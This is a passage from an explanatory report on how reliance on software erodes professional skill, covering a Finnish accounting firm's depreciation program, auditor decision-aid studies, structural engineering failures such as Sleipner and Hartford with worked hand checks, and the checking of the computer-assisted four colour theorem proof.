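One of the accountants had managed fixed assets before the program arrived but had since lost the ability to do it unaided. Another had always used the program and so had never properly learned to do the work without it. Their work looked the same while the program was running.

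### Why reliance might feed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened by adapting a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a problem and so weakens the slower, more lasting solution. Their example is a tired person who drinks more coffee instead of sleeping better.

Accountants at the company had a tedious and difficult task. They could make it easier by becoming good at it, which takes years, or by handing it to the program, which brought relief at once. Since nothing went wrong with the program, they became complacent. They stopped following what it was doing, keeping up with the tax rules and assessing the reports, all of which had maintained their skill. As their skill declined, the task became harder to do unaided, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

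A second loop involved the managers. The program saved time, which improved the company's performance, so they saw no reason to spend money on maintaining a skill that nobody seemed to need. With less pressure from managers, the accountants became even less attentive.

In this model, a program's explanations can help people who read them understand the task, but they can also make it feel safer to rely on the program, because an explanation is there if anyone needs it.

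The model fits the interviews, but so does a simpler explanation: the program was always right, so people stopped practising and their skill faded. The model adds that declining skill caused further reliance. At this company the accountants could hardly have felt the task getting harder, because they no longer did it. To show this loop, researchers would have to measure skill and reliance repeatedly and see whether reliance rose after skill fell. The researchers presented the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and relevant, but this did not test cause and effect.

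### How much the case can prove

The 2023 study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the company. Only four of them had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2020 and covered events as far back as 2008, so the study depends heavily on memory. Even the dates are uncertain, since the company used the program for seven years according to the 2023 paper but for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper.

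Nobody tested the accountants' skill before the program arrived, while they used it or after it was gone, so we don't know how much skill they lost or how quickly. Other factors probably contributed to the trouble. The company lost its best-informed accountant at a critical time and switched to a system that lacked an essential function, and its managers did not fully realise how much of the work the old program had been doing. Even a skilled accountant might have missed a step under those conditions.

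The case also provides little evidence about automation bias, because the accountants had almost no wrong outputs to follow. It seems unlikely that they would have caught a serious error in the program's reports, but this is an inference from the fact that they did not examine the reports and in some cases did not know what the program was calculating.

Still, this is better evidence of skill erosion than the spreadsheet experiments provide. The accountants admitted to a weakness that reflected badly on them, their team leader agreed that "the skills had eroded", and the company paid outsiders to fix the errors.

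### Recovery

The accountants taught themselves the task again, partly by working backwards from the old program's records. They could still open these for long-standing clients, so they calculated depreciation in Excel and compared their results with the program's figures. They also studied the tax rules and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote instructions for future use.

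The company held workshops on example cases and sent its accountants to courses run by the Chamber of Commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. Managers also wanted the whole team to have the know-how, with the team leader helping only when nobody else could.

By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were improving. One accountant described checking the tax figures in Excel as "painstaking" but said it brought clarity to the whole process. People should relearn a lost skill faster than others learn it for the first time, but the study doesn't compare how quickly individual accountants progressed.

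The manager of the accounting team was frustrated that the company had dropped the program without an equivalent replacement. But he saw a benefit in what he called "a good return to the roots", because someone who has lost the know-how will not be alarmed when software produces a number that makes no sense. He also said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". Rinta-Kahila reports that the manager still considers the program highly beneficial and thinks complacency left his team unprepared.

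This view is defensible, because the program produced correct reports for years with far less work, and the company might have avoided much of the damage by finding out what the program did before switching it off. Whether the program was worth using overall depends on how the hours it saved compare with the consultants' fees, the retraining and the lost trust. The researchers do not give those figures.

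### The theory of technology dominance

Researchers had predicted this kind of decline well before the Finnish company bought its program. In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted "expert systems", programs meant to give less experienced staff access to specialists' knowledge. By the late 1990s the firms had largely given up on these systems. To explain why, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998. It deals with people who let a decision aid take the lead in their professional judgement.

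*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) sets out the theory's eight original propositions. The first four concern when people rely on a decision aid. Beginners rely on one because they have little experience to draw on. Experienced people rely on one when the task is complex, they know the aid well and it approaches the problem much as they would.

The next two concern the quality of decisions. An expert who uses an expert-level system should make better decisions than before, but a novice may make worse ones, because the novice has to interpret the information that goes into the system and cannot judge whether its answer is reasonable.

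The theory's last two propositions are that long use of a decision aid erodes its users' skills, and that widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. The theory uses "deskilling" to mean both losing skills and failing to learn them.

The Finnish accountants match this description well. Their task was complex, they knew the program thoroughly, and they could have looked up how it reached its results. Sutton and colleagues cite the case as evidence that skills decline, a change that is usually hard to observe because it takes years to appear after people start using a system.

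In an earlier article, *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) judged that the theory's propositions about reliance had held up well in many tests, but that the evidence on deskilling was preliminary. They also thought that who chooses to rely on a system mattered less than it once had, because firms increasingly left their staff little choice.

### Auditors tested without their software

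Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an independent opinion on them. The large audit firms have long had their own software to guide this work. Restrictive programs lead the auditor through a set procedure with detailed guidance, while others leave more to the auditor's judgement.

Dowling, Leech and Moroney used this difference in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008). They asked auditors from three large international firms to list, without their firm's software, the main business risks facing clients in a familiar industry. Auditors need to know these risks to decide where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Auditors who normally used software with little decision support listed more of the relevant risks than those whose software provided more support.

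This study is closer to a proper test than anything in the Finnish case, because the researchers took the tool away and measured what people knew. But the firms may have differed in more than their software. A firm that gives its auditors less guidance may also recruit different people, train them differently or have more varied clients, and a comparison of only three firms can't separate these influences. The researchers called the study exploratory.

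The result probably reflects skills the auditors never learned more than skills they lost. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the auditors had about six years' experience on average. Firms had been using such software for more than a decade, so most of the auditors had probably worked with it from the start. Listing risks from memory is also a different task from noticing that a program has overlooked one, although someone who doesn't know of a risk is unlikely to notice that the program left it out.

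Arnold and colleagues also describe a similar 2012 study in which Stuart and Prawitt compared auditors from two firms. Auditors from the firm with more formalised procedures did as well as the others on two simple tasks but significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm had just hired less able people, they might have done worse on the simple tasks too, although those tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

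A 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues avoids the problem of comparing firms. One group of management accountants learned a subject with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another searched printed material. The computer group did better on projects during the course, but several weeks later it had retained less and did worse on a test taken without any materials. This shows that people can do better work with a tool yet learn less from doing it, although the experiment covered weeks of study rather than years of professional practice.

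Restrictive software can also narrow what people look for while they are using it. In 2011 Seow asked novices to evaluate a company's internal controls, the procedures that protect it against error and fraud. Some used software that led them through a fixed list of controls, while others used a version that showed a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Novices with the fixed list were more likely to miss weaknesses it did not cover, much as readers of mammograms miss more of the cancers that their software leaves unmarked.

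Other evidence comes from what auditors say about themselves and each other. *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012) reported qualitative evidence that auditors knew less if they had used decision aids for longer and depended on them more. In later interviews, senior auditors told Axelsen that the juniors moving up knew less than earlier juniors had. Experienced people often believe this about their successors, so it is weak evidence without a test. Juniors' confidence in their own ability is no more reliable. At one large firm, new auditors believed that the software had made them better at the job than their predecessors, while their seniors doubted that they could manage without it.

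### Can software teach the people who use it?

If the problem in Finland was that nobody opened the explanations, a program could show them automatically. Arnold and colleagues tested this with 67 novice accountants during a three-day training course. The participants worked through six re-enacted client cases with four versions of the software, which showed explanations either automatically or only on request and used either an ordinary screen layout or one that grouped information the way experts do.

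Automatic explanations and the expert layout each brought the novices' understanding of how the key concepts relate closer to that of experts. This suggests that the Finnish company's program might have taught its users more if it had shown explanations automatically, instead of only when users pressed a key, which they seldom did.

All four groups in the experiment used the software, so the results don't show whether even the best version teaches as much as doing the work by hand. The experiment also lasted only three days, whereas the Finnish accountants had years to get used to their program. Over a longer period, people may learn to click past an automatic explanation as easily as they ignore an optional one.

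### Audit firms and AI

In the 2025 study *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic applied the theory to newer tools. They interviewed 14 people, most of them at the four largest audit firms, and did not observe a loss of competence so far. The firms said they limited the risk by using AI for narrow tasks, keeping it optional and training their staff. However, one firm had more than 10,000 people in 14 countries using its AI platform.

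Several interviewees worried that auditors early in their careers might lose interest in routine work and never gain the experience it used to provide. Others were less concerned because they expected the skills behind such work to become obsolete. One partner said that if a firm automates only small parts of the audit, its AI gets too little experience to work well, but if the firm hands over tasks that require judgement, its auditors lose experience.

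The researchers observed no loss of skill, but this is not very reassuring, because they tested nobody's skill and half of the interviewees were partners, who have an interest in presenting their firms' tools as safe. Only one interviewee was an auditor below the rank of manager. The managers of the Finnish company would probably have given equally confident answers in 2014.

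## Do structural engineers catch errors in computer analysis?

Nobody knows what share of errors in computer analysis structural engineers catch, because errors corrected in the office rarely leave a public record. Inquiries into failures give a detailed but lopsided picture. In four well-documented cases, engineers missed mistakes that a few lines of arithmetic could have at least partly exposed. In three of them, people also saw the structure move or crack beforehand and failed to act. A loss of skill caused by software may not fully explain these failures, since the Quebec Bridge fell in 1907 for rather similar reasons, and teachers were already worried about students' grasp of structures in the 1970s.

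### What the program calculates

Engineers use finite element analysis to work out how a structure responds to load. The program divides the structure into many small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. For each element, it has a rule that links the forces on the nodes to how far they move. A spring is the simplest example. If a pull of 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a tonne, stretches it by 1 mm, then 30 kN stretches it by 3 mm. A building needs thousands of such rules at once, so the program combines them into one set of equations:

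K u = f

The list f contains the loads, u contains the unknown movements of the nodes, and K describes the stiffness of all the elements together. The program solves for the movements and then calculates the forces inside each element.

The engineer specifies the loads, the material's behaviour, the supports (the nodes that cannot move or turn) and the mesh, which is the pattern of elements. Large elements average out forces that change sharply over a short distance. The program solves the equations accurately even if these choices don't match the real structure.

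### A beam with the wrong supports

Suppose an 8 m beam supported at both ends carries 20 kN per metre. The total load is 160 kN, so each support pushes up with 80 kN. The engineer also needs the bending moment, which is the turning effect the beam must resist at a given point. If the ends can turn freely, the moment is greatest in the middle. One support pushes up with 80 kN at 4 m from the middle, and the load on that half pushes down with 80 kN at an average distance of 2 m. The moment is therefore 80 × 4 − 80 × 2 = 160 kNm, which matches the standard formula, wL²/8.

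Now suppose the real beam simply rests on two walls, but the engineer's model holds its ends rigid.

| | Real beam, ends free to turn | Faulty model, ends fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total support reactions | 160 kN | 160 kN |
| Bending moment at midspan | wL²/8 = 160 kNm | wL²/24 = 53 kNm |
| Bending moment at each end | 0 | wL²/12 = 107 kNm |
| Sag at midspan | 5wL⁴/384EI | wL⁴/384EI |

(E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section.)

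An engineer who adds up the support reactions gets 160 kN and finds nothing wrong. A more thorough equilibrium check passes too, because the midspan and end moments add up to 160 kNm in both columns. A second program would give the same results if the engineer entered the same fixed ends. A beam designed from this model would have only a third of the strength it needs at midspan. To find the error, someone has to look at the real connection and judge whether it can stop the ends of the beam from turning.

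Knowing both formulas makes this easier, because an engineer who expects 160 and sees 53 may recognise the answer for fixed ends. CROSS, a British scheme for engineers to report safety concerns confidentially, recommends that designers know these standard results or keep them to hand. It gave this advice after a case in which someone found that a force in an engineer's finite element model did not exist, and the engineer was reluctant to check.

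Measuring the finished beam gives another chance to notice the error, since it will sag five times as far as the model predicts.

### Hartford: bars that nothing held in place

The designers of the Hartford Civic Center had a chance to catch an error in their computer analysis when the roof sagged twice as far as their program had predicted. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. After it collapsed in 1978, investigators found that some bars in the top layer were overloaded by more than 800%, according to ASCE. The designers had applied the loads to a simplified model that did not reveal these weak areas.

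A long bar under compression can bow sideways and fail well before the steel itself is crushed. Engineers have known since the eighteenth century how to estimate the load at which this happens:

P = π²EI/L²

The length L is the distance between points where something holds the bar in place. If a brace halfway along is missing, L doubles and the bar can carry only a quarter as much. According to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, which draws on the 1978 investigation, diagonals braced the top bars in the interior of the roof, but nothing stopped the top bars along the edges from bending sideways. The designers had also chosen a cross-shaped section, which bends and twists more easily than a tube.

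An engineer could have checked this by hand by finding the long compressed bars on the drawings, working out what held each one in place, and putting the true length into the formula. Missing braces alone may not account for an overload of 800%, but the check would have shown that the edge bars were far too weak.

The designers could have done this before construction, and they had several reasons to do it afterward. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* describes complaints from the public, who could see the roof sagging. The city asked the designers about it, and they again defended their work. Five years later the roof collapsed under about half the snow load it was meant to carry.

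Martin and Delatte attribute much of the failure to overconfidence in the computer's results. That is plausible, but the designers also had a strong incentive to believe the program's results. Admitting a mistake once the roof was up would have been expensive and embarrassing no matter how they had done the calculation.

### Sleipner: a force that was half what it should have been

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, with a concrete base made of 24 hollow cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with water. On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord when a tricell wall gave way. The base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was injured, but the loss totaled about $700 million.

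The platform's operator, Statoil, investigated. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements. Where the wall failed, the calculated shear forces were 53% of the correct values. Shear forces tend to slide one part of a wall past the part next to it.

The mesh was too coarse and its elements were distorted. To keep the tricell walls thin, the engineers had shortened them by filling in the sharp corners, which cut the number of elements across each wall from six to four. NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use simulation, later published an exercise based on the case, *The Sleipner Incident* (2016). In it, a similarly distorted mesh gives a shear force that is wrong by 48% where the program calculates it, and by 62% if the engineer takes that value as the force at the end of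 the wall.

This force is easy to check by hand. Water presses evenly on the wall and each end carries half the load, so the shear at each end is pL/2, where p is the pressure and L is the wall's length. The wall in the NAFEMS exercise is 5 m long. At a depth of 65 m the pressure is about 650 kN per square metre, so the shear is 650 × 5/2 = 1,625 kN for each metre of the wall's height. A program that found 53% of this would give about 860 kN. That result would have failed the equilibrium check that the faulty beam passes.

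Even the same coarse mesh should have been enough to get the right figure. Finite element programs calculate forces at the nodes as well as stresses inside the elements. The nodal forces balance the applied load, so in the exercise they give the correct shear however coarse the mesh is.

The engineers checked parts of the design by hand, but they relied on software to choose which parts. According to *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), the software tested several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load and selected the critical ones for manual checking. It underestimated the force at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it did not select them. Radiologists face the same problem when detection software fails to mark a tumour.

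An outside verification company expressed concern about irregular elements in the mesh, and the design team reviewed them and corrected some. It left the elements in the tricells unchanged. These were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, and according to the program's handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. The team checked the mesh against this rule of thumb but did not compare the result with pL/2, which would have taken a few minutes.

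### Did a hand calculation predict the depth at which Sleipner failed?

A computer analysis later predicted the depth at which Sleipner failed, though the prediction is sometimes attributed to a hand calculation. The design firm hired Michael Collins and Frank Vecchio of the University of Toronto to study the wall, and they used a finite element program with a more realistic model of reinforced concrete. Its first run predicted failure under 62 m of water, close to the actual figure of about 65 m.

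The standard design formula for the wall's strength was much less accurate. Collins and colleagues report that the Norwegian code of the time predicted failure at a depth of 120 m. For the planned depth of 70 m, the wall had to withstand 105 m with the usual safety margin. The article does not make entirely clear whether the 120 m figure assumes the correct forces. If it does, an engineer could have corrected the shear force by hand, applied the formula and still approved the wall.

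Statoil's inquiry similarly concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a sound design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. A hand check would have exposed the error in the program's output, but whether it would have saved the platform depends on how the engineers responded to a force almost twice as large as they expected.

The design of the replacement is good evidence that the engineers still had the skill. The lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day, and correcting the computer analysis would take time, so the company decided to use the slide-rule methods with which the first platforms of this type had been designed 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, the engineers had finished the whole design by hand and the builders had completed most of the structure. The new base was ready for its deck in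 April 1993.

Veterans of the early platforms may have done much of this work, so it doesn't show that younger engineers could have managed without them. But the organisation as a whole had the skill to check analyses by hand, and its problem in 1991 was that nobody had used that skill on the part that failed.

### Nicoll Highway: the wrong strength for the clay

On 20 April 2004, an excavation for a new underground railway line in Singapore collapsed, killing four workers. The excavation was 30 m deep and the collapsed section was 80 m long, according to Endicott's *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*. The Nicoll Highway next to it sank by up to 13 m.

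A concrete wall propped by steel struts held back soft marine clay. Its designers used Plaxis, a finite element program for soil. Water escapes from this kind of clay very slowly, so the relevant strength is its undrained shear strength, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2021). The designers instead entered the friction properties of drained soil and had the program calculate the undrained strength from them.

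The simple soil model that the designers selected makes soft clay look too strong because it leaves out a rise in water pressure. Soft clay tends to shrink when it is sheared, but the trapped water prevents this. The water pressure rises instead and pushes the grains apart, which weakens the clay.

Typical values for soft clay, not those of the Singapore site, show roughly how large the error is. At a depth where the grains carry a vertical pressure of 100 kPa and a sideways pressure of 59 kPa, the average pressure is about 80 kPa. With a friction angle of 24 degrees, the simple model gives the clay a strength of 80 × sin 24° ≈ 32 kPa. Engineers who test soft clay at such a depth often measure about 22 kPa. The model therefore overstates the clay's strength by almost 50%, which makes the wall seem to need less strength than it does.

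An engineer could have found this error by calculating the strength implied by the model at a few depths and comparing it with strengths measured on site. A reviewer might also have questioned the wall's thickness, since ground like this would typically require a wall about twice as thick, according to STRUCTURE magazine. But the thickness is easier to question in hindsight. The designers had some reason to expect a thinner wall to be enough, because the contractor had strengthened the clay near the bottom of the excavation with two layers of cement grout.

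The soil model was only part of the cause, so, as with Sleipner, correcting one number might not have prevented the collapse. Tunnels & Tunnelling's *Inquiry blasts lax site and design* reports that the official Committee of Inquiry blamed the inadequate design of the wall and the walers, the horizontal beams that pass the wall's load to the struts. The committee also found that people on the project had not taken warnings seriously and that the collapse could have been prevented.

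Create's *The construction failures that caused the Nicoll Highway collapse* reports that Singapore's building authority afterwards called for a check on all uses of Plaxis. The transport authority now requires both drained and undrained analyses, along with a proper "back analysis". In a back analysis, engineers adjust a model to match measured movements. This can reveal that the original assumptions were wrong, but an engineer can also adjust the numbers until an alarming movement looks normal.

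### Florida: an independent review that left out the joint

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto the road below and killed six people. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated the load on a joint and the joint's capacity. The load was almost double what FIGG had calculated, according to Construction Dive.

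The bridge was a concrete truss, and the joint connected an end diagonal to the deck. The vertical part of the force in such a diagonal holds up the end of the bridge, while the horizontal part pushes along the deck and has to be resisted by the joint. If the support carries 4,000 kN and the diagonal rises at 30 degrees, the horizontal force is 4,000/tan 30° ≈ 6,900 kN. These numbers are invented, and a real joint is more complicated, but a rough calculation like this should reveal an error of a factor of two.

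FIGG had hired another firm, Louis Berger, to review the design independently. The review missed the errors, and the NTSB named it as a contributing cause. Florida's transport department had not approved Louis Berger for this kind of work, and the firm's budget was too small to evaluate the joints. Equipment World's *NTSB* adds that the firm had not analysed the bridge at each stage of construction, which it said would have taken more time and money than it had. This was a serious gap because a half-built bridge can carry its load quite differently from a finished one.

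NTSB staff also said the firm lacked the required experience. But even a skilled reviewer will miss faults in a joint they do not examine, just as people who searched spreadsheets missed errors in cells they never opened. Hiring a different firm made the review independent of FIGG's mistakes, which helps little if the review leaves out the part that contains them.

Large cracks appeared at the joint before the collapse. The NTSB criticised FIGG's responsible engineer for failing to recognise what they meant and for not getting an independent review of the plan to repair the damage. The cracks were evidence independent of the computer model, so by then nobody needed to find an error in the model to recognise the danger.

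### Software faults and modelling errors

None of the four inquiries mainly blamed a software bug. Sleipner comes closest, because the stresses the program calculated did not balance the load. But this is a known limitation of coarse meshes, and the engineers had chosen the mesh.

Sometimes the software itself is at fault. CROSS (2026) published a report from an engineer who had found wrong data for a steel section in a program's database. An engineer can catch such a fault by comparing the values with a published table or by repeating the analysis in a different program. NAFEMS also recommends testing software on problems with known answers before using it. These checks are worthwhile but do little to catch modelling errors, because an engineer can still enter the wrong supports into a program that has passed every test.

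*What we're learning from CROSS*, from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, describes a slab for which a modelling error led the analysis to underestimate both the sag and the steel reinforcement required. The builders put in less than half the necessary reinforcement, and the slab cracked and needed major strengthening. Nobody had done basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model, and no experienced engineer had overseen the final drawings. For a simple slab that spans in one direction, the first hand check would be to treat a strip one metre wide as a beam and estimate its bending moment as wL²/8.

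It is hard to tell how common such cases are. IStructE's *Digital reflections* describes a review of more than 900 CROSS reports, of which 43% involved digital processes and 22% involved calculation errors. These are not error rates, because engineers choose what to report and nobody counts the projects that went well. Engineers also use software so widely that a problem can easily involve software that didn't cause it. A 2026 IStructE survey found widespread use of spreadsheets and finite element analysis, according to the Institution's journal, *The Structural Engineer*.

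### The Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge collapsed into the St Lawrence River on 29 August 1907, during construction, killing 75 workers. Its designers had calculated everything by hand and still made the kind of mistake that engineers now make with computers.

Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. A longer bridge needs heavier steel, and the steel has to carry its own weight. But as the design progressed, the designers did not revise their weight estimate, which was too low. With that input, their results would be wrong even if all their arithmetic was correct. They could have found the error by adding up the weight of the members on their drawings.

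Cooper learned of the extra weight in 1906, after the manufacturer had made much of the steel, and judged the higher stresses acceptable. The government's railway department had earlier proposed that another engineer review the plans, but Cooper objected and the department backed down. In August 1907, engineers on site noticed growing bends in some of the main compression members. They argued over whether the steel had been bent before installation. Cooper finally sent a telegram saying that no more load should be added, and the bridge fell the same afternoon.

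The Quebec failure closely resembles the later ones. People at both Hartford and Quebec had seen the structure deform and found reasons not to worry. The independent review in Florida was inadequate, and Quebec had none. We still lack a baseline, because one case can't establish how often engineers of Cooper's time caught their mistakes. But it does show that engineers can fail to check, or to believe the evidence, without a computer having eroded their skill.

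### Testing engineers' understanding

An engineer who reviews a computer model needs some idea of what the answer should look like. Brohn and Cowan (1977) tested civil engineering students for this by asking them to sketch approximate bending moment diagrams for a series of two-dimensional structures. These diagrams show how the bending moment varies along each member. For the 8 m beam with free ends, the diagram is a single curve, zero at the supports and highest in the middle. With fixed ends, the moment is largest at the supports and changes direction on the way to the middle. Someone who can sketch both would have a good chance of noticing when a model has the wrong supports.

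Brohn and Cowan concluded that the average student was less able than one should expect. Desktop computers had hardly reached engineering offices by 1977, and most students still learned to analyse structures by hand. Software is therefore unlikely to have caused the students' poor results, which suggest that students can learn to carry out a calculation without learning to predict its outcome.

Brohn developed a 20-question test and used it in a 15-year study, with graduates who joined the engineering firm Ove Arup as the control group. More than four decades after the first results, Brohn (2021) still lamented in *Viewpoint* how poorly civil engineering graduates understood structures.

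In *Qualitative Analysis of Structures*, Curtin (1991) reported that senior engineers at Curtin's own practice thought young graduates had less and less feel for how structures behave. Curtin was sceptical at first, because old engineers have always grumbled about the young, but checked the claim and was "disturbed by the findings". In *Towards an Improved Teaching of Structural Behaviour*, Caprani (2010) also said that students' physical intuition had declined in recent years.

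Field, Burvill and Weir (2003), in *Student difficulties in structural distillation*, asked engineering students to draw free body diagrams. A free body diagram shows one part of a structure in isolation, with all the forces acting on it, and the hand checks of the Sleipner wall and the Florida joint start with one. Students in two major courses were significantly deficient at this, although they had done satisfactorily in the subjects meant to teach it. Field and colleagues blamed how those subjects were taught and assessed, which had trained students in a narrow technique.

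These studies are better evidence that the problem is old than that understanding has declined. Understanding was already disappointing in the first test, and the later studies used different tasks and different students. The student population has also changed. The Ove Arup Foundation points to the universal use of software in practice, but also to wider participation in higher education and changes in what students learn before university. Any of these could lower the average score. Software may have made matters worse by removing the practice through which young engineers once learned what they had missed as students. It is reasonable to suspect this kind of missed learning, but these tests can't confirm it.

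The tests also cover students and recent graduates, while experienced engineers usually approve designs. Sketching a diagram is also a different skill from finding a mistake in someone else's model. A closer test would have practising engineers review models with deliberately planted errors, such as a wrongly fixed support. Without scores from such a test, we can't say whether engineers check computer models any better than accountants check spreadsheets.

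### Professional guidance and AI

*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends a renewed emphasis on structural mechanics in teaching and more robust ways of calculating internal forces. Collins and colleagues go further, arguing that engineers should always do simple hand calculations, which can provide most of the important design figures for any structure, however complex. They also note that Sleipner's expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures did not detect the errors.

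This advice seems right for forces that follow from balance alone, such as the shear in the tricell wall. It is harder to apply where the forces depend on how stiff each part is compared with its neighbours. In the NAFEMS exercise, hand calculation gives the exact shear force but overestimates the bending moment and underestimates the compression along the wall by about 10%. Engineers can still use such estimates to catch large errors, provided they know whether the estimates are likely to be too high or too low.

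The Institution now encourages universities to teach much the same skill that Brohn tested. Its *Using qualitative analysis methods* recommends teaching students to sketch bending moments, shear forces and deflections without numbers. It takes account of limited teaching resources and focuses on improving existing courses rather than replacing them.

Newer guidance deals with AI. In June 2025 the Institution held a roundtable on what widespread use of AI might mean for structural safety. Its guidance page, IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, lists creating finite element models and designing structural elements among the possible uses. A companion document, IStructE's *Calculation models*, applies the principles of the Institution's general guidance on calculation software to large language models. In the United States, NCSEA's *Structural engineering report explores the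 future of AI adoption, workforce and teams* says that senior engineers want younger colleagues to know the fundamentals well before they rely on AI. In the same report, 65% said that improving knowledge of new technology, software and advanced techniques was an important goal for their firms.

Engineers who set up a model themselves have to decide how the ends of each beam are held, even if they decide wrongly. If an AI system makes that choice, the engineer may never think about it. The analysis of the 8 m beam would still give reactions of 160 kN and moments that balance, and the engineer could not tell from those totals that its ends had been modelled as fixed. To find out, the engineer would have to open the model and compare its supports with the drawings.

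## How did mathematicians check proofs that relied on computation?

Since 1976, several famous proofs have contained more calculation than anyone could work through by hand. Mathematicians checked them mainly by repeating the calculation with other programs and machines and comparing the results. They rarely face the engineer's problem of a finite element model that does not match the building, because mathematical statements are exact and each step of a proof either follows from earlier ones or does not. The most serious errors that came to light were in the parts people had worked out themselves.

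### A wrong proof that stood for eleven years

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. The four colour theorem states that this is true of every map. Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics, published a proof in 1879. The proof was wrong, but nobody pointed this out until Percy Heawood in 1890.

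Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, describes Kempe's argument. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. He showed by counting that it must contain a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the rest. If the missing country has two or three neighbours, a colour is left for it. If it has four neighbours in four different colours, Kempe could free a colour by swapping two colours, such as red and green, along a connected chain of countries.

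When a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps at once. Heawood showed that the two swaps can interfere with each other and leave adjacent countries with the same colour.

Kempe's argument was short enough for any mathematician to read in full, so length doesn't explain why the flaw survived. Peter Guthrie Tait's 1880 proof of the theorem also had a gap, which Julius Petersen pointed out in 1891. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) quotes Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, as saying that proofs are wrong "half the time". His remark wasn't a measurement, but it suggests that hand checking was never a very high standard.

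### What people and the computer did in 1976

Kempe's proof was flawed, but his plan was sound. A configuration is a small group of countries, and a set of configurations is "unavoidable" if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is "reducible" if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. If any map needed five colours, the smallest such map could not contain a reducible configuration. An unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations would therefore prove the theorem.

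Countries with two, three or four neighbours are reducible. Nobody could show the same for a country with five, so mathematicians replaced it with larger groups of countries. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a diamond of four five-sided countries, which has a ring of six countries around it. The ring can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after colour swaps. A patient person can check all 31, but the number roughly triples with each country added to the ring, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings.

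Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed the proof of the four color theorem in 1976. They used a computer to test about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours. They estimated that checking the output for one of the more difficult configurations by hand would have taken someone five years of 40-hour weeks.

Appel and Haken constructed the unavoidable set by hand, using a method called discharging. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, so a country with five neighbours gets 1 and one with seven gets −1. In the maps that matter, these charges add up to 12. Rules then move charge between countries without changing the total, so at least one country still has a positive charge at the end. Appel and Haken used 487 rules and examined about 10,000 possible surroundings of such a country to show that one of their configurations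 always appeared.

### Who checked which part

Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter Dorothea each read every section of the part of the proof done by hand. Appel's daughter Laurel then spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but 50 immediately. The other 50 took five days to fix.

Haken found this reassuring because a configuration that turned out not to be reducible could easily be replaced with others. A single error would therefore not invalidate the proof the way one had invalidated Kempe's.

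The journal chose two leading specialists as referees. Frank Allaire, who had been close to finishing a proof of his own, checked the reducibility part, and Jean Mayer checked the discharging. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going over the details with Mayer. The refereeing was unusually thorough, but Mayer's check was not fully independent because Appel was there to explain each step.

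Ulrich Schmidt, a German student with one year for a master's thesis, did the most extensive outside check of the proof that Thomas knew of when he wrote *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Schmidt got through about 40% of the discharging part and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. His finding probably started the rumours in the early 1980s that the proof had collapsed. According to Wilson, the only other errors people have found are a drawing error in one configuration and a few misprints. This short list is weaker evidence that the proof is correct if few people looked for errors, and Appel and Haken themselves wrote in 1986 that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail.

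### A simpler proof and a formal one

In 1993 Robertson, Sanders and two colleagues decided to find out for themselves whether the four-colour theorem was true. Their paper, *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), gives two reasons why doubt remained about the original proof. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part that people were supposed to verify. They found the second reason more disturbing. They began to read the original proof, gave up after about a week, and spent a year making their own.

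It used the same approach, but with 633 configurations instead of 1,482 and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. They also used a formal language to write the argument that the set of configurations is unavoidable, so that a computer could check that too. Two of Thomas's students each verified one of the two computer parts, and Gašper Fijavž, a student elsewhere, wrote separate programs that confirmed both. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) describes another program written to reproduce the proof.

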